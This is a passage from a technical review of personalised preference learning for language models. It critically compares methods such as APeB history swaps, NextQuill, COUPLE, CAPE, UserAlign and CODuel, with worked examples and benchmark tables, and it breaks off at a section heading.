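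A model that ignores the user's history scores 50% when every pair of responses appears twice, once with each of two histories that call for opposite choices. The pooled models scored much the same on Poddar and colleagues' two types of simulated user.

Off-the-shelf language models struggled both to predict preferences and to write suitable responses. Jin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is almost necessary for a model to use feedback in its prompt. After fine-tuning, models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters outperformed the off-the-shelf ones. The researchers improved the response-writing models further by using the personalised reward model to select training examples.

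Fine-tuning helped Wang and colleagues' in-context models much less, and they mostly memorised their training data. These models were several times smaller, and their data contained few distinct types of user. Either difference could explain why fine-tuning helped less, but no experiment has separated the two. The language models that Jin and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may need less training.

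*HorizonBench* (2026) extends the idea to five answers per question, each written for a different value of one preference, and keeps only questions that five language models all get wrong without the user's history. Such filtering makes a test better at detecting whether a model uses the history, but less representative of ordinary use, where one answer is often better for nearly everyone. A gain of 20 points on such a test could correspond to a much smaller gain in a real service.

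### Giving the model someone else's history

Real people can't supply the correct answer for a reversed history, but researchers can swap one person's history for another's. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with records from a video platform that also sells products. In each case, a shopper searched, looked at several products and bought one within 30 minutes. Each shopper's history covers up to 60 days before the search and includes videos watched and products viewed, liked or bought.

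To rule out the possibility that language models were relying on memorised links between search terms and products, the study used 500 shopping sessions and varied only the shopping history, keeping each session's search and candidate products fixed. Each model compared the purchased product with the others the shopper had viewed, given no history, a different shopper's history of equal length, or the shopper's own history.

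| History given to the model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Another shopper's | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| The shopper's own | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |

Giving the models another shopper's history made them slightly less accurate than giving them none, while the shopper's own history raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The gain therefore comes from information about the right person, not from extra text in the prompt. These are also off-the-shelf models, so the difficulty Jin and colleagues found does not extend to every kind of history. A list of purchases may be easier to interpret than a set of chosen and rejected answers.

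The history helped much less in the benchmark's main task, where a model picks the purchased product out of about 14 candidates. When the search was vague, GPT-5.2 ranked the right product first 25.6% of the time with the shopper's history and 23.8% without it. In another test on 500 sessions, shuffling the histories lowered DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 24.2% to 21.9%. Each of these two rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the drop is weak evidence by itself.

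Even the larger gain does not show that the models inferred people's tastes. A history could help simply because someone buys the same brand again. The platform may also have used that history to decide which products to show most prominently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ranking and stock affect what people buy, and the swap changed the models' input but not what each shopper experienced.

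A harder test would swap the histories of two people who saw the same products and bought different ones. If the predictions swapped too, the model would be using differences that matter for that choice. Swapping the histories of two random shoppers is an easier test because they may differ in obvious ways, such as how much they usually spend. Few public datasets include enough cases where different people chose between the same options to run the harder test.

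### Training on the difference a history makes

*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison between having a user's history and having none into a training method. It trains the language model that writes the text, without using a reward model. The model learns to reproduce real users' Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, each from a query and the same person's earlier writing.

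Some words in a review depend mainly on the subject, such as the name of a film's lead actor. Others depend on the writer, such as a favourite phrase. To separate them, the method runs the model twice for each word that the user wrote and calculates

effect of history = P(word | query, history, earlier words) − P(word | query, earlier words).

The model works with tokens, which may be parts of words. If the effect is above 0.05, the word gets a weight between 0.7 and 0.9 in the training loss. All other words get a weight of 0.1.

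Suppose a user's review calls a film "gripping". The model gives this word a probability of 30% with the user's history and 5% without it, so the effect is 0.25 and the weight is, say, 0.9. The word "film" has a probability of 80% with the history and 78% without it, so its weight is lower, say 0.1. An error on "gripping" then counts nine times as much as an equal error on "film".

A second loss tries to predict the user's words from the difference between the two runs alone. If the method subtracts the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, each word's prediction is proportional to

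P(word with history) / P(word without history).

For "gripping", this ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. If "good" has a probability of 0.10 with the history and 0.20 without it, its ratio is 0.5. With only these two words to choose from, the difference would give "gripping" a probability of 92% (6/6.5), compared with 75% for the ordinary prediction with the history.

Training can lower the second loss by making the user's word more likely when the model sees the history or less likely when it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues found that a history changes the raw scores more in NextQuill than in an ordinary fine-tuned model, and they take this as evidence of stronger preference learning. But the loss directly rewards such differences, so this result, too, is partly due to the method's design.

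The better evidence is how closely the generated reviews match what the users wrote. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both methods in the table use the history.

| Reviews | Ordinary fine-tuning, 3B | NextQuill, 3B | Ordinary fine-tuning, 7B | NextQuill, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.166 | 0.232 | 0.388 | 0.412 |
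| Films | 0.157 | 0.202 | 0.314 | 0.325 |
| CDs | 0.151 | 0.198 | 0.319 | 0.324 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage grows with model size, but on this measure it is much smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Moving to the larger model helped far more than changing the training method.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave the high weight to the same number of randomly chosen words. The 3B model then scored 0.181 on books, 0.157 on films and 0.152 on CDs. Nearly all of the gain on films and CDs disappeared, so it matters which words get the extra weight.

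It is less clear that these words express preferences. The researchers don't observe a user's characteristics, so they use the user's history as a proxy. Their causal formula compares the user with one whose characteristics are set to zero, but no such person exists. A model given no history instead predicts roughly what an average reviewer would write. The measured effect is then how one person's writing differs from the average, which can be useful but isn't the effect of an intervention on that person.

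Using an empty history as the baseline could also give a high weight to words that are not specific to the user, because adding anybody's reviews to the prompt may make typical review language more likely. Using another person's history instead, as in Yang and colleagues' check, would remove much of this effect. The query also contains the user's star rating and review title, which already reveal much of what the user thought of the product, so the history may mostly help predict style.

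Zhao and colleagues also checked whether one possible confounder, a product's popularity, could explain the results. NextQuill had higher ROUGE-1 scores for both popular and less popular products, but ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on METEOR, another measure of overlap, for films and for popular CDs. As with other methods that learn from a user's own writing, the results concern what people would write, not what they would choose to read.

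### Changing the values behind an answer

The causal model in COUPLE, a method from Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, links a person's values to an answer. It describes values with scores from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important) on dimensions such as tradition, security and self-direction. The structure is

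values → ideas that express them → answer,

with other influences, such as tone and wording, acting on both steps. Statisticians call this a structural causal model. It can answer a counterfactual question by inferring the background influences from what happened, changing one cause and working out the new result with the background held fixed.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is whether schools should abandon uniforms. The original answer is in favour of keeping them, and the target values are 5 for self-direction and 4 for hedonism (the importance of pleasure and comfort).

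1. **Attribution.** A language model extracts the main ideas from the answer, including that uniforms reflect school traditions and that freedom may harm discipline. From these it infers a score of 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction. It treats the remaining text as background.
2. **Intervention.** The system replaces the inferred scores with the target ones if the two sets differ by more than a threshold.
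3. **Prediction.** The language model writes new ideas that fit the target scores, taking into account that the two values are compatible and that self-direction matters more. It then turns these ideas into an answer, using the original as a guide. The new answer argues that choosing clothes supports independence and self-expression, with comfort as a bonus.

In the previous section's terms, this is a counterfactual about the same occasion, because the method tries to change only the values. It prompts a language model for both the attribution and the prediction instead of estimating the links between values and answers from data on people. The new answer therefore reflects that model's assumptions about how people with certain values would argue.

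Guo and colleagues tested the method on 396 questions with 15 target profiles taken from surveys of ten countries and five groups. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average error between the target scores and the values expressed in the answers was 1.43, compared with 2.18 when the prompt simply listed the target values. With DeepSeek-R1, the errors were 1.08 and 1.72, respectively.

Much of this improvement did not need the counterfactual step. Keeping the causal model but writing each answer from scratch, instead of revising an original, raised the error only to 1.55 with GPT-4.1-mini, which preserves 85% of the gain. With DeepSeek-R1 the error rose to 1.42, so about half the gain depended on starting from the original answer. The full procedure worked poorly with smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B its error was 2.36, slightly worse than the 2.34 from listing the values, although fine-tuning on worked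 examples from a stronger model reduced it to 2.04.

The scoring somewhat favours COUPLE because the judge infers values by the same procedure as COUPLE's first step, although it uses a different language model. Human annotators also favoured COUPLE, rating its answers closer to the target values than the simple prompt's in 64% of comparisons and further away in 10%. However, they judged how well the answers matched a stated profile, not which answers they would want themselves.

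These profiles describe populations, and a population's average can misrepresent everyone in it. A country's score of 3 for tradition could come from half its people scoring 1 and half scoring 5. Adapting the method to one person would require that person's own scores and evidence that people prefer answers that reflect their values. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still want to hear the best case against school uniforms.

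### Effects on models and effects on people

None of these methods estimates a causal effect on a real person's choice. They differ in what they change and in how the researchers check the result:

| Method | What changes | What it measures | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reversal | Labels on past choices | A reward model's sensitivity to the labels | Rules of simulated users |
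| Jin and colleagues' evaluation | Feedback history | Whether a model's output follows the history | Synthetic preferences |
| History swap in APeB | Whose history the model receives | How much the right person's history helps | Real purchases |
| NextQuill | Whether the model receives a history | The history's effect on each predicted word | Texts by real users |
| COUPLE | Target values | How well a rewritten answer expresses them | Survey profiles, with model and human judges |

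The simulated users are programs whose rules determine what a user with the reversed history would choose, so the label-reversal test checks a genuine counterfactual choice. The purchases and reviews come from real people, but each record contains only what someone did given their actual history and circumstances.

Sensitivity to evidence about the user is worth testing, because a model that ignores all such evidence cannot personalise anything. Sensitivity tests are better at exposing these models than at confirming that a model responds correctly to the evidence. For example, a model could respond strongly to a user's history by relying on a stereotype, and be wrong about the individual.

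Estimating an effect on someone's choice requires changing what that person sees. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in a study with volunteers, although general improvements to the answers may partly explain their result. A further test could apply the idea of a history swap to people by also offering each volunteer an answer tailored to someone else. If volunteers preferred the answers tailored to them, general quality could not easily explain that preference.

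## How much feedback does a new user have to give?

Ten choices, each between two responses, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most that many preference profiles. The number is lower if users don't always pick the response they prefer. If they pick it 90% of the time, each choice carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. Ten choices then carry at most 5.3 bits, enough to identify one profile out of about 40.

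A service faces a cold-start problem with each new user because it must answer well with little or no feedback from that person. The problem is manageable only because preferences are related. Fifteen unrelated yes-or-no preferences would give 32,768 possible profiles, too many to tell apart with ten choices between two answers, even if the user never chose wrongly. If nearly everyone has one of eight common combinations, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify which one a user has. A system can learn these combinations from earlier users. Reward factorisation and meta-learning both rely on this, so the new user's feedback has to determine only a few weights.

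### An impossibility result and its scope

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue for a much stricter limit. They write that a transformer cannot adapt to unseen reward functions from binary choices in its prompt, however expressive it is and however much data it has. Their theorem covers a narrower case, with three assumptions:

- Users choose by the Bradley–Terry model.
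- Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ.
- The transformer has a single, simplified attention layer, which averages the user's choices and applies one fixed matrix to the result.

For any pair of responses, let d be the features of the first minus those of the second. For each of the user's past choices, let z be +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The model computes m, the average of z × d over those choices, and predicts that the user will choose the first response of a new pair with probability σ(mᵀUd). The matrix U is learned from earlier users and is the same for everyone.

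As the choices accumulate, m approaches the average of tanh(½dᵀθ) × d. The predictions would be correct for every user only if the matrix U could recover θ from this average, whatever θ is. No single matrix can do this for all users, because tanh flattens out and so the average is not a linear function of θ.

Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in a single feature, always by +1 or −1. The chosen response's value minus the rejected one's averages 0.46 for a user with a weight of 1, and 0.91 for a user with a weight of 3. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the first user's weight but gives 1.96 for the second. The model then predicts an 88% chance that the second user will choose the response with more of the feature, when the true chance is 95%.

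That error doesn't change the ranking, but errors with several features may. With two independent features of this kind, a user with weights of 3 and 1 produces averages of 0.86 and 0.10. If U treats the features alike, the model gives the first feature over eight times the weight of the second, although the user gives it only three times the weight. The model could then misrank a pair that differs mainly in the second feature.

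The user's choices contain the missing information. Someone who picks the response with more of the feature 95% of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3. PReF fits a new user's weights with logistic regression, which makes this calculation separately for each user. With known features and enough varied choices, its estimate approaches the true weights. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to PReF, which drops the third assumption, the fixed linear step. Methods that use a nonlinear encoder or a full transformer also drop this assumption, but they have no general guarantee of success.

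In tests by Sun and colleagues, however, a full transformer (GPT-2) predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for simulated users like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for users whose weights came from a different distribution. The earlier model trained on cat and dog lovers failed in a similar way on bird and rabbit lovers. The drop in accuracy shows that GPT-2 learned a poor rule from its training users, not that binary choices contain too little information.

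Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up randomly until it reaches a threshold, and it builds up faster when the reward gap is larger. This gives

reward gap = ½ × (average of z) / (average response time).

A gap of 1 produces averages of 0.46 and 0.23 (in the model's units of time), and a gap of 3 produces averages of 0.91 and 0.15, so the formula recovers both gaps. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy rose to 87.5% on unfamiliar simulated users but fell by two points on familiar ones.

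The researchers also used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of food lotteries. For people held out of training, 16 choices gave 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without, while four choices gave 60.5% and 58.1%. These people had also rated every food beforehand, and the model used those ratings as features, so they had supplied far more than 16 answers. Response times may be harder to use with a chatbot, because they also depend on how long the chatbot's responses are and whether the user gets distracted. The formula also needs averages over repeated choices, which the researchers obtain by pooling people with the same reward. A single new user can't provide those averages without answering the same question many times.

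### Why earlier users need to differ

Sharing base rewards helps a new user only if earlier users' choices varied enough to distinguish those rewards. Suppose there are two base rewards, accuracy and warmth, and all earlier users weight them equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two. A model that counts some of a response's accuracy as warmth would still predict all of those choices correctly, but not the choices of a new user who cares only about accuracy. That user's feedback would have to correct the base rewards as well as determine the weights.

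*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states this idea as a formal condition. For user weights λ and an error g in the base rewards, the average of (λᵀg)² over users must stay above zero whenever g could change which response is best. In the example, all users have λ = (1, 1), so the error g = (1, −1) gives zero and nobody's choices reveal it. The choices of a user with λ = (1, 0) would reveal it. The condition always holds if users' weights vary in every dimension.

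Kang proves that under this user diversity condition, a learner that always acts on its best current estimate has bounded regret, meaning that the total reward lost by not giving each user their best response never exceeds a fixed limit. With logged choices, each tenfold reduction in the average loss takes about the same number of additional choices. If the condition fails, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls user diversity both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

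The claim that the diversity condition is necessary looks weaker because the proofs' other assumptions seem to guarantee it. The proofs assume that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that in each model every user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin. If the diversity condition failed, the set would contain two models that give every user the same rewards but recommend different responses, which the margin rules out. If diversity always holds, the lower bound has no cases to apply to. Kang's result for logged data doesn't assume diversity separately.

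The theory also concerns a fixed group of users who keep returning. Its main simulation had ten users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user. It supports the intuition that varied users help a system learn shared structure, but it doesn't estimate how much feedback a new user must give.

### Choosing the next question

The simplest case is a user who never makes mistakes and whose reward has two weights. Only the direction of the weights affects the user's rankings, and at first it could lie anywhere in a full circle. Each choice between two responses rules out the directions on one side of a line through the centre. Ten random questions narrow the direction to a range of about 33° on average, and ten evenly spaced ones narrow it to 18°. A system that picks each question after seeing the last answer can halve the range every time, which leaves 360°/1,024, or about 0.35°, after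 ten questions. Real systems gain much less, because people make mistakes and a pair of responses that would halve the range may not exist.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, ask about criteria directly, such as how much the user wants humour or formal definitions. The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or states no preference, so one answer can carry up to 2.6 bits. Their method, CAPE, represents the user by a hidden variable z and updates its beliefs after each answer with Bayes' rule:

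P(z | all answers) ∝ P(latest answer | question, z) × P(z | earlier answers).

In one version of CAPE, z is the user's type. Suppose casual and formal users are equally common, and 80% of casual users and 10% of formal ones want a conversational tone. A new user says they don't want a conversational tone. The formal type gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the casual type gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that the user is formal rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If 70% of formal users and 20% of casual ones want formal definitions, then without the system asking about definitions, the chance that this user wants them rises from 45% to 61%.

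CAPE can choose the question expected to reduce its uncertainty about z the most. In this example, the question about tone provides 0.40 bits of information on average, and the one about definitions provides 0.19. A question that splits each type evenly provides none, even though its answer is the hardest to predict. The common shortcut of choosing the question with the least predictable answer would therefore pick the least informative of the three.

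### When to stop asking

UserAlign, from Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, looks for the best response to a single prompt. A model first generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. UserAlign represents each one by a list of features and keeps a set of weights that remain plausible for the user. It then repeats these steps:

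1. Find the response that scores highest under the best estimate of the weights.
2. Find the challenger that could beat it by the most under any plausible weights.
3. If that largest possible lead is at or below a threshold ε, stop and return the first response. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two.

Suppose responses A, B and C have features (4, 1), (0, 5) and (3, 3), and the plausible weights are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Under the best estimate of (0.5, 0.5), C scores highest. B would beat C by 2 if the weights were (0, 1), and A would beat C by 1 if they were (1, 0). UserAlign therefore asks the user to choose between B and C. If the user picks C, the weights (0, 1) are no longer plausible, and the largest possible lead over C falls to 1. UserAlign then stops if ε = 1, but asks about A next if ε = 0.5.

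Pădurean and colleagues proved that a version of this rule that allows for noisy choices returns a response within ε of the best with high probability, and they bounded the number of questions. That version needs too many questions to be practical. To reduce the number, UserAlign treats every answer as correct and discards all weights inconsistent with any answer. The guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut. If 10% of answers are mistaken, ten answers have a 65% chance of including at least one mistake, which would rule out the user's true weights. Most mistakes probably involve responses that the user likes about equally, and these do less harm.

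### Questions that earlier answers settle

Some questions are wasteful because the user has in effect already answered them. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect these questions with a lightweight automatic evaluator that scores responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. Each choice then shows which score differences the user accepted.

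Suppose a user once chose a response that was 2 points more correct but 1 point less clear than the alternative, a difference of (2, −1). Another time, they chose one that was equally correct and 1 point clearer, a difference of (0, 1). A new pair differs by (4, −1), which equals 2 × (2, −1) + (0, 1), so any weights that agree with both earlier choices also favour the first response in the new pair. A difference of (1, −2) can't be built by adding non-negative multiples of the earlier differences, and neither can its reverse, so that comparison is worth asking the user about. The differences that can be built this way form a cone, and the user's earlier choices already settle all of them.

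The researchers proved that, under assumptions about how clearly responses differ, the share of questions wasted on responses that the cone rules out shrinks towards zero. They then trained three language models with the same number of questions for every method. Win rates on three benchmarks were 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than with the best alternative. These results are weak evidence about new users, because language models made all the choices and the cone started from comparisons collected in advance.

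### Imagining what each possible user would want

The methods so far choose from existing questions or responses. CRED, from Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generates new ones by counterfactual reasoning. It learns people's preferences about how robots should move and does not concern language models, but its way of choosing questions is general:

1. Sample many possible sets of reward weights from the current beliefs about the user.
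2. Keep a few that differ strongly from one another.
3. For each one, generate the behaviour that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
4. Ask the user to compare the two behaviours whose comparison should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most.

For a delivery robot, one set of weights might favour the shortest route and another might avoid asphalt. CRED would plan the best route under each set, and the person would choose between them. Two random routes might differ in ways that hardly matter under either set, and the person's choice would then provide little information about the weights.

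If the shortest route avoids asphalt, both sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so a comparison can't show which set fits the user. CRED therefore also searches for imaginary surroundings, such as a street map with different surfaces, in which the best behaviours differ in ways that reveal more about the user's preferences. A chatbot could similarly write one answer for each of two hypothetical users, on a prompt chosen to bring out the difference between them, though Tung and colleagues did not test this.

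### Learning while serving many users

Asking a user for feedback can also mean showing them a worse answer. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) measure this effect in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, using a simulated tutoring service where each student asks 24 questions. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles and the student picks one. The system's loss is how far both displayed answers fall short of the best one for that student, so showing a poor answer to learn about the student increases the loss.

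The CODuel method starts with no data. After each session, it updates a model of how preferences vary across students and uses it as the starting estimate for the next student. It chooses each pair of answers by weighing the immediate loss against what the student's choice would reveal. With 20 questions left, a pair that adds 0.1 to the immediate loss is worthwhile if the student's choice should reduce the loss on each remaining question by more than 0.005. On the last question, the information has no further use, so CODuel shows the two answers it predicts the student will like best.

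Data from earlier students can also mislead the system about a new one. CODuel uses its model of the population only after at least eight sessions, and only while that model predicts choices better than a learner that treats each student separately. In a simulated population with no shared structure, the loss was within 1% of the loss without sharing when this check was in place, and 13% higher when it was removed.

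### How many answers the methods used

Learning each user's preferences from scratch takes far more feedback. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate reward model to one user's choices and uses it to steer a language model's next words. The table compares it with the other methods.

| Method | Answers per user | Who answered | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 ratings | Simulated users | 77–87% of the benefit of knowing the full profile | 72–82% for the average profile, with no questions |
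| UserAlign, food advice | 5 or 10 comparisons for one prompt | Real people with their own tastes | Wins of 79% or 86% over the default answer | 73% or 77% with random questions |
| CRED | 6 comparisons per task | 25 real people with assigned preferences | Correlations of 0.97 and 0.78 with the true reward | 0.75 and 0.57 with random behaviour and surroundings |
| CODuel | 24 choices during normal use | Simulated students | 44–48% of avoidable loss removed | 27–30% without sharing between students |
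| T-POP | 40–60 comparisons to reach its peak | GPT-4o | Average score 15% higher | Amulet, which takes preferences as text |

Most of CAPE's result comes from information about users in general. Answers written for the average user provide 72–82% of the benefit, and five questions add only four to six points. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saves about one question in six. Bose and colleagues also report that CAPE needs 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask them. But that model did worse than the average profile in three of the four subject areas, so it is a weak baseline. CAPE also has to learn from complete profiles of earlier users, which few services have.

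CODuel also benefited more from sharing information across students than from planning its questions ahead. Removing the population model increased the avoidable loss by 29–31%, whereas replacing the forward-looking choice of pairs with a greedy one made no clear difference. The benefit of sharing grew as more students arrived. CODuel's loss was 14–16% lower than that of learning each student separately in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27–31% lower in the last. The students were simulated by a language model, which agreed with two of the researchers on 73–74% of the comparisons they checked. The two researchers agreed with each other on 70%.

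UserAlign has the best evidence from real people. Five chosen comparisons did about as well as ten random ones, but with 120 participants per method, neither gap in the table exceeds two standard errors. For images, the gap after 20 comparisons was only three points. Everyone answered a fixed number of questions, so the study did not test the stopping rule. Sessions lasted 7.5 minutes on average, including the final evaluation. The method starts over with each new prompt.

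CRED's participants found its questions easier to answer than those of the two alternatives, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 and 5. Ease matters because hard questions tire people and probably make their answers noisier. The researchers had told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics. The high correlations therefore show that CRED can recover a simple preference that people have clearly in mind, but people may be less consistent about their own tastes.

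T-POP's result is the hardest to interpret. Its simulated users wanted answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting, which a real user could request in a word. To test robustness, Qu and colleagues reversed some of the users' choices at random. The method scored 0.656 with correct choices, 0.610 with about half reversed and 0.493 with about 90% reversed, compared with 0.451 with an untrained reward model. Choices reversed half the time carry no information about the user, yet the method kept more than three quarters of its gain over the untrained model. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than learning the user's preferences.

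### When a question is worth asking

Suppose each comparison takes 20 seconds and a poorly suited answer takes the user a minute to correct. Five comparisons take 100 seconds. If they reduce the share of poorly suited answers from 30% to 20%, they save an average of six seconds per request, so the user recovers the time spent on them after 17 requests. Someone with a single question would be better off with an answer written for the average user. A regular user would benefit from the comparisons if the preferences they reveal stay valid for long enough.

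A wrong guess can do much more harm than wasting a minute. Bose and colleagues give the example of treatment for back pain, where a physical therapist wants clinical detail and a patient wants simple instructions. A patient who misunderstands the clinical version may not realise anything is wrong, and so may never correct it. But asking can also make answers worse. In an earlier benchmark they cite, 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse match than a generic answer.

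UserAlign's threshold ε sets how large a possible improvement must be to justify asking a question. However, the rule uses the largest improvement under any plausible weights, however unlikely, so UserAlign may ask about remote possibilities. CODuel's calculation uses the expected improvement and the number of requests still to come, which is closer to what the user cares about. It includes the loss in quality from showing a worse answer but not the time the student spends reading two answers instead of one.

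Many questions could also wait until after the first answer. If the user replies that the answer was too technical, that one remark identifies both the criterion and the direction of the error, which might otherwise take several comparisons. This works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. For the patient with back pain, it would be safer to ask about medical training first.

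## Do better personalised reward models produce better responses?

Most of the results so far measure how accurately a reward model ranks existing responses, but a more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to new responses that suit users better. The accuracies are also hard to compare, because a method's lead over a pooled model can shrink from 20 points to one when the dataset changes.

### Where the users come from

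The "users" in the main datasets range from scoring rules to real people:

| Dataset | Who makes the choices | What high accuracy shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P | Rules that pick the response with the higher GPT-4 score on one quality, such as honesty | The model can tell which rule applies | Whether people choose by such rules |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models | The model can recover a mixture from a few choices | Whether people's tastes resemble these mixtures |
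| PRISM and personalised Chatbot Arena data | Real people, in their own conversations | The model predicts real choices | Whether new responses would please the same people |
| PersonaFeedback | Annotators who choose on behalf of a written persona | The model reads a description much as other people do | Whether the person described would agree |

UF-P-2 is the version of Poddar and colleagues' UF-P dataset with two types of user. The same two types appear in training and testing and disagree on every pair of responses, so one past choice is in principle enough to identify a user's type. The model must then predict which response GPT-4 rated higher on the quality that type prefers, which is hard but requires no further inference about the user. A high score on UF-P-2 is therefore weak evidence that a method could infer more complicated tastes.

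Tests on real people have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows the best possible score. If 80% of people's choices match their preferences, a perfect model of those preferences would be 80% accurate. An accuracy of 65% could then reflect a poor model or inconsistent people, and a handful of choices from each person is too few to tell which.

### One comparison and its puzzles

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their preference-aligned test-time training with eight other methods. Every user was simulated and supplied four past choices. These are some of the accuracies with a model of half a billion parameters:

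| Method | UF-P-2 (two types) | UF-P-4 (four types) | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| In-context learning | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The UF-P-2 test has 832 cases, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This makes the first three methods hard to tell apart on this test. The gap between the last two is more than twice its standard error.

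Variational preference learning scored 75% in the original paper and 50% here. The drop may well come from the embedding collapse that Kim and Kim described, which would give a score of about 50% on this test. Model size can't explain it, because Poddar and colleagues got 75% with GPT-2, an older and weaker model than the one Wang and colleagues used. Whether the embeddings collapse may depend on details of training. Poddar and colleagues made four or eight copies of each training pair, each with a different sample of the user's past choices, and found this essential on larger datasets.

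The data also differ between papers, even when the simulated users have the same two types. Nam and colleagues' pooled model scored 58%, and Kim and Kim's scored 62.6%, so their tests probably included pairs on which both types agree. For example, if the types agreed on half the pairs, and a pooled model got 75% of those and half of the rest right, it would score 62.5% overall. Such a test leaves less room for personalisation to improve accuracy.

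Results on PersonalLLM vary even more. Pooled models scored 86.4% in Bose and colleagues' test, 90.5% in Lee and colleagues' and 48.8% in this one. The simulated users must have agreed about most pairs in the first two tests. In the third, knowing what most users like did not help. Accuracies that different papers report on PersonalLLM may therefore not be comparable.

Tuning may also explain the differences. Wang and colleagues ran the original authors' code and followed each paper's advice on settings, but that advice was meant for other models and data. They also developed the winning method, so they know best how to get good results from it.

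Meta reward modelling beat the pooled model by 20 points with two types of user, but by only one point with four. Its usual design has two base rewards, which suits a population that differs in one way. On PRISM, which uses data from real people, Cai and colleagues found that meta reward modelling led the pooled model by about one point. They found variational preference learning no better than the pooled model.

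Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) got worse results on PRISM in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They tested seven personalised reward models on people held out of training, and all seven did worse than a pooled model, with accuracies of 49% to 63% against 64.5%. This isn't an exact replication, because they built every reward model on a small general-purpose language model, whereas LoRe and PReF started from stronger models. They also report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM result because of a data preparation problem. That would explain why later teams could not match the 71% that Bose and colleagues published.

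### Guiding a model word by word

Rezk and colleagues then tested whether accurate reward models lead to better text. They reasoned that training a separate policy for each user is too expensive, so a service would more likely use reward-guided decoding. In this method, one shared language model proposes several possible next words, and the system picks the word with the highest

log(probability of the word) + λ × reward of the text so far, including the word,

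where λ sets the influence of the reward.

Suppose the language model gives "study" a probability of 50% and "look" 20%, so the log probability of "study" is 0.92 higher. If the user's reward is 0.5 higher for "look", the system still writes "study" when λ = 1, but writes "look" when λ = 2. Two reward models can therefore give different scores for the same user and still produce the same text, if neither outweighs the language model's probabilities. The reward model also has to score unfinished sentences, although most reward models learn only from complete responses.

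Rezk and colleagues first tested how often this combined score ranks existing responses correctly, which they call policy accuracy. On Reddit summaries, where the users had simple two-way preferences about style, LoRe's reward accuracy was 82.6% and its policy accuracy was 81.0% with the largest language model. A simpler method, which trains a small network for each user, had a reward accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of 55.1%. The language model's own probabilities ranked 64.6% of the pairs correctly, so adding the simpler method's reward made the ranking worse.

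The researchers compared the methods' rankings on the two measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These values are low, but each test compared only about eight methods. Between two unrelated rankings of eight items, τ has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

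Rezk and colleagues also report a complete inversion on PRISM, where variational preference learning had the best policy accuracy, at 63.8–66.4%, despite a reward accuracy 9.5 points below the pooled model's. This evidence is thin because, to save computation, the test used only one pair from each of 139 people. The pooled model's policy accuracy was 64.5% with all four language models, which was higher than variational preference learning's with two of them. Variational preference learning's largest lead was less than three pairs.

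### Accurate rewards, similar titles

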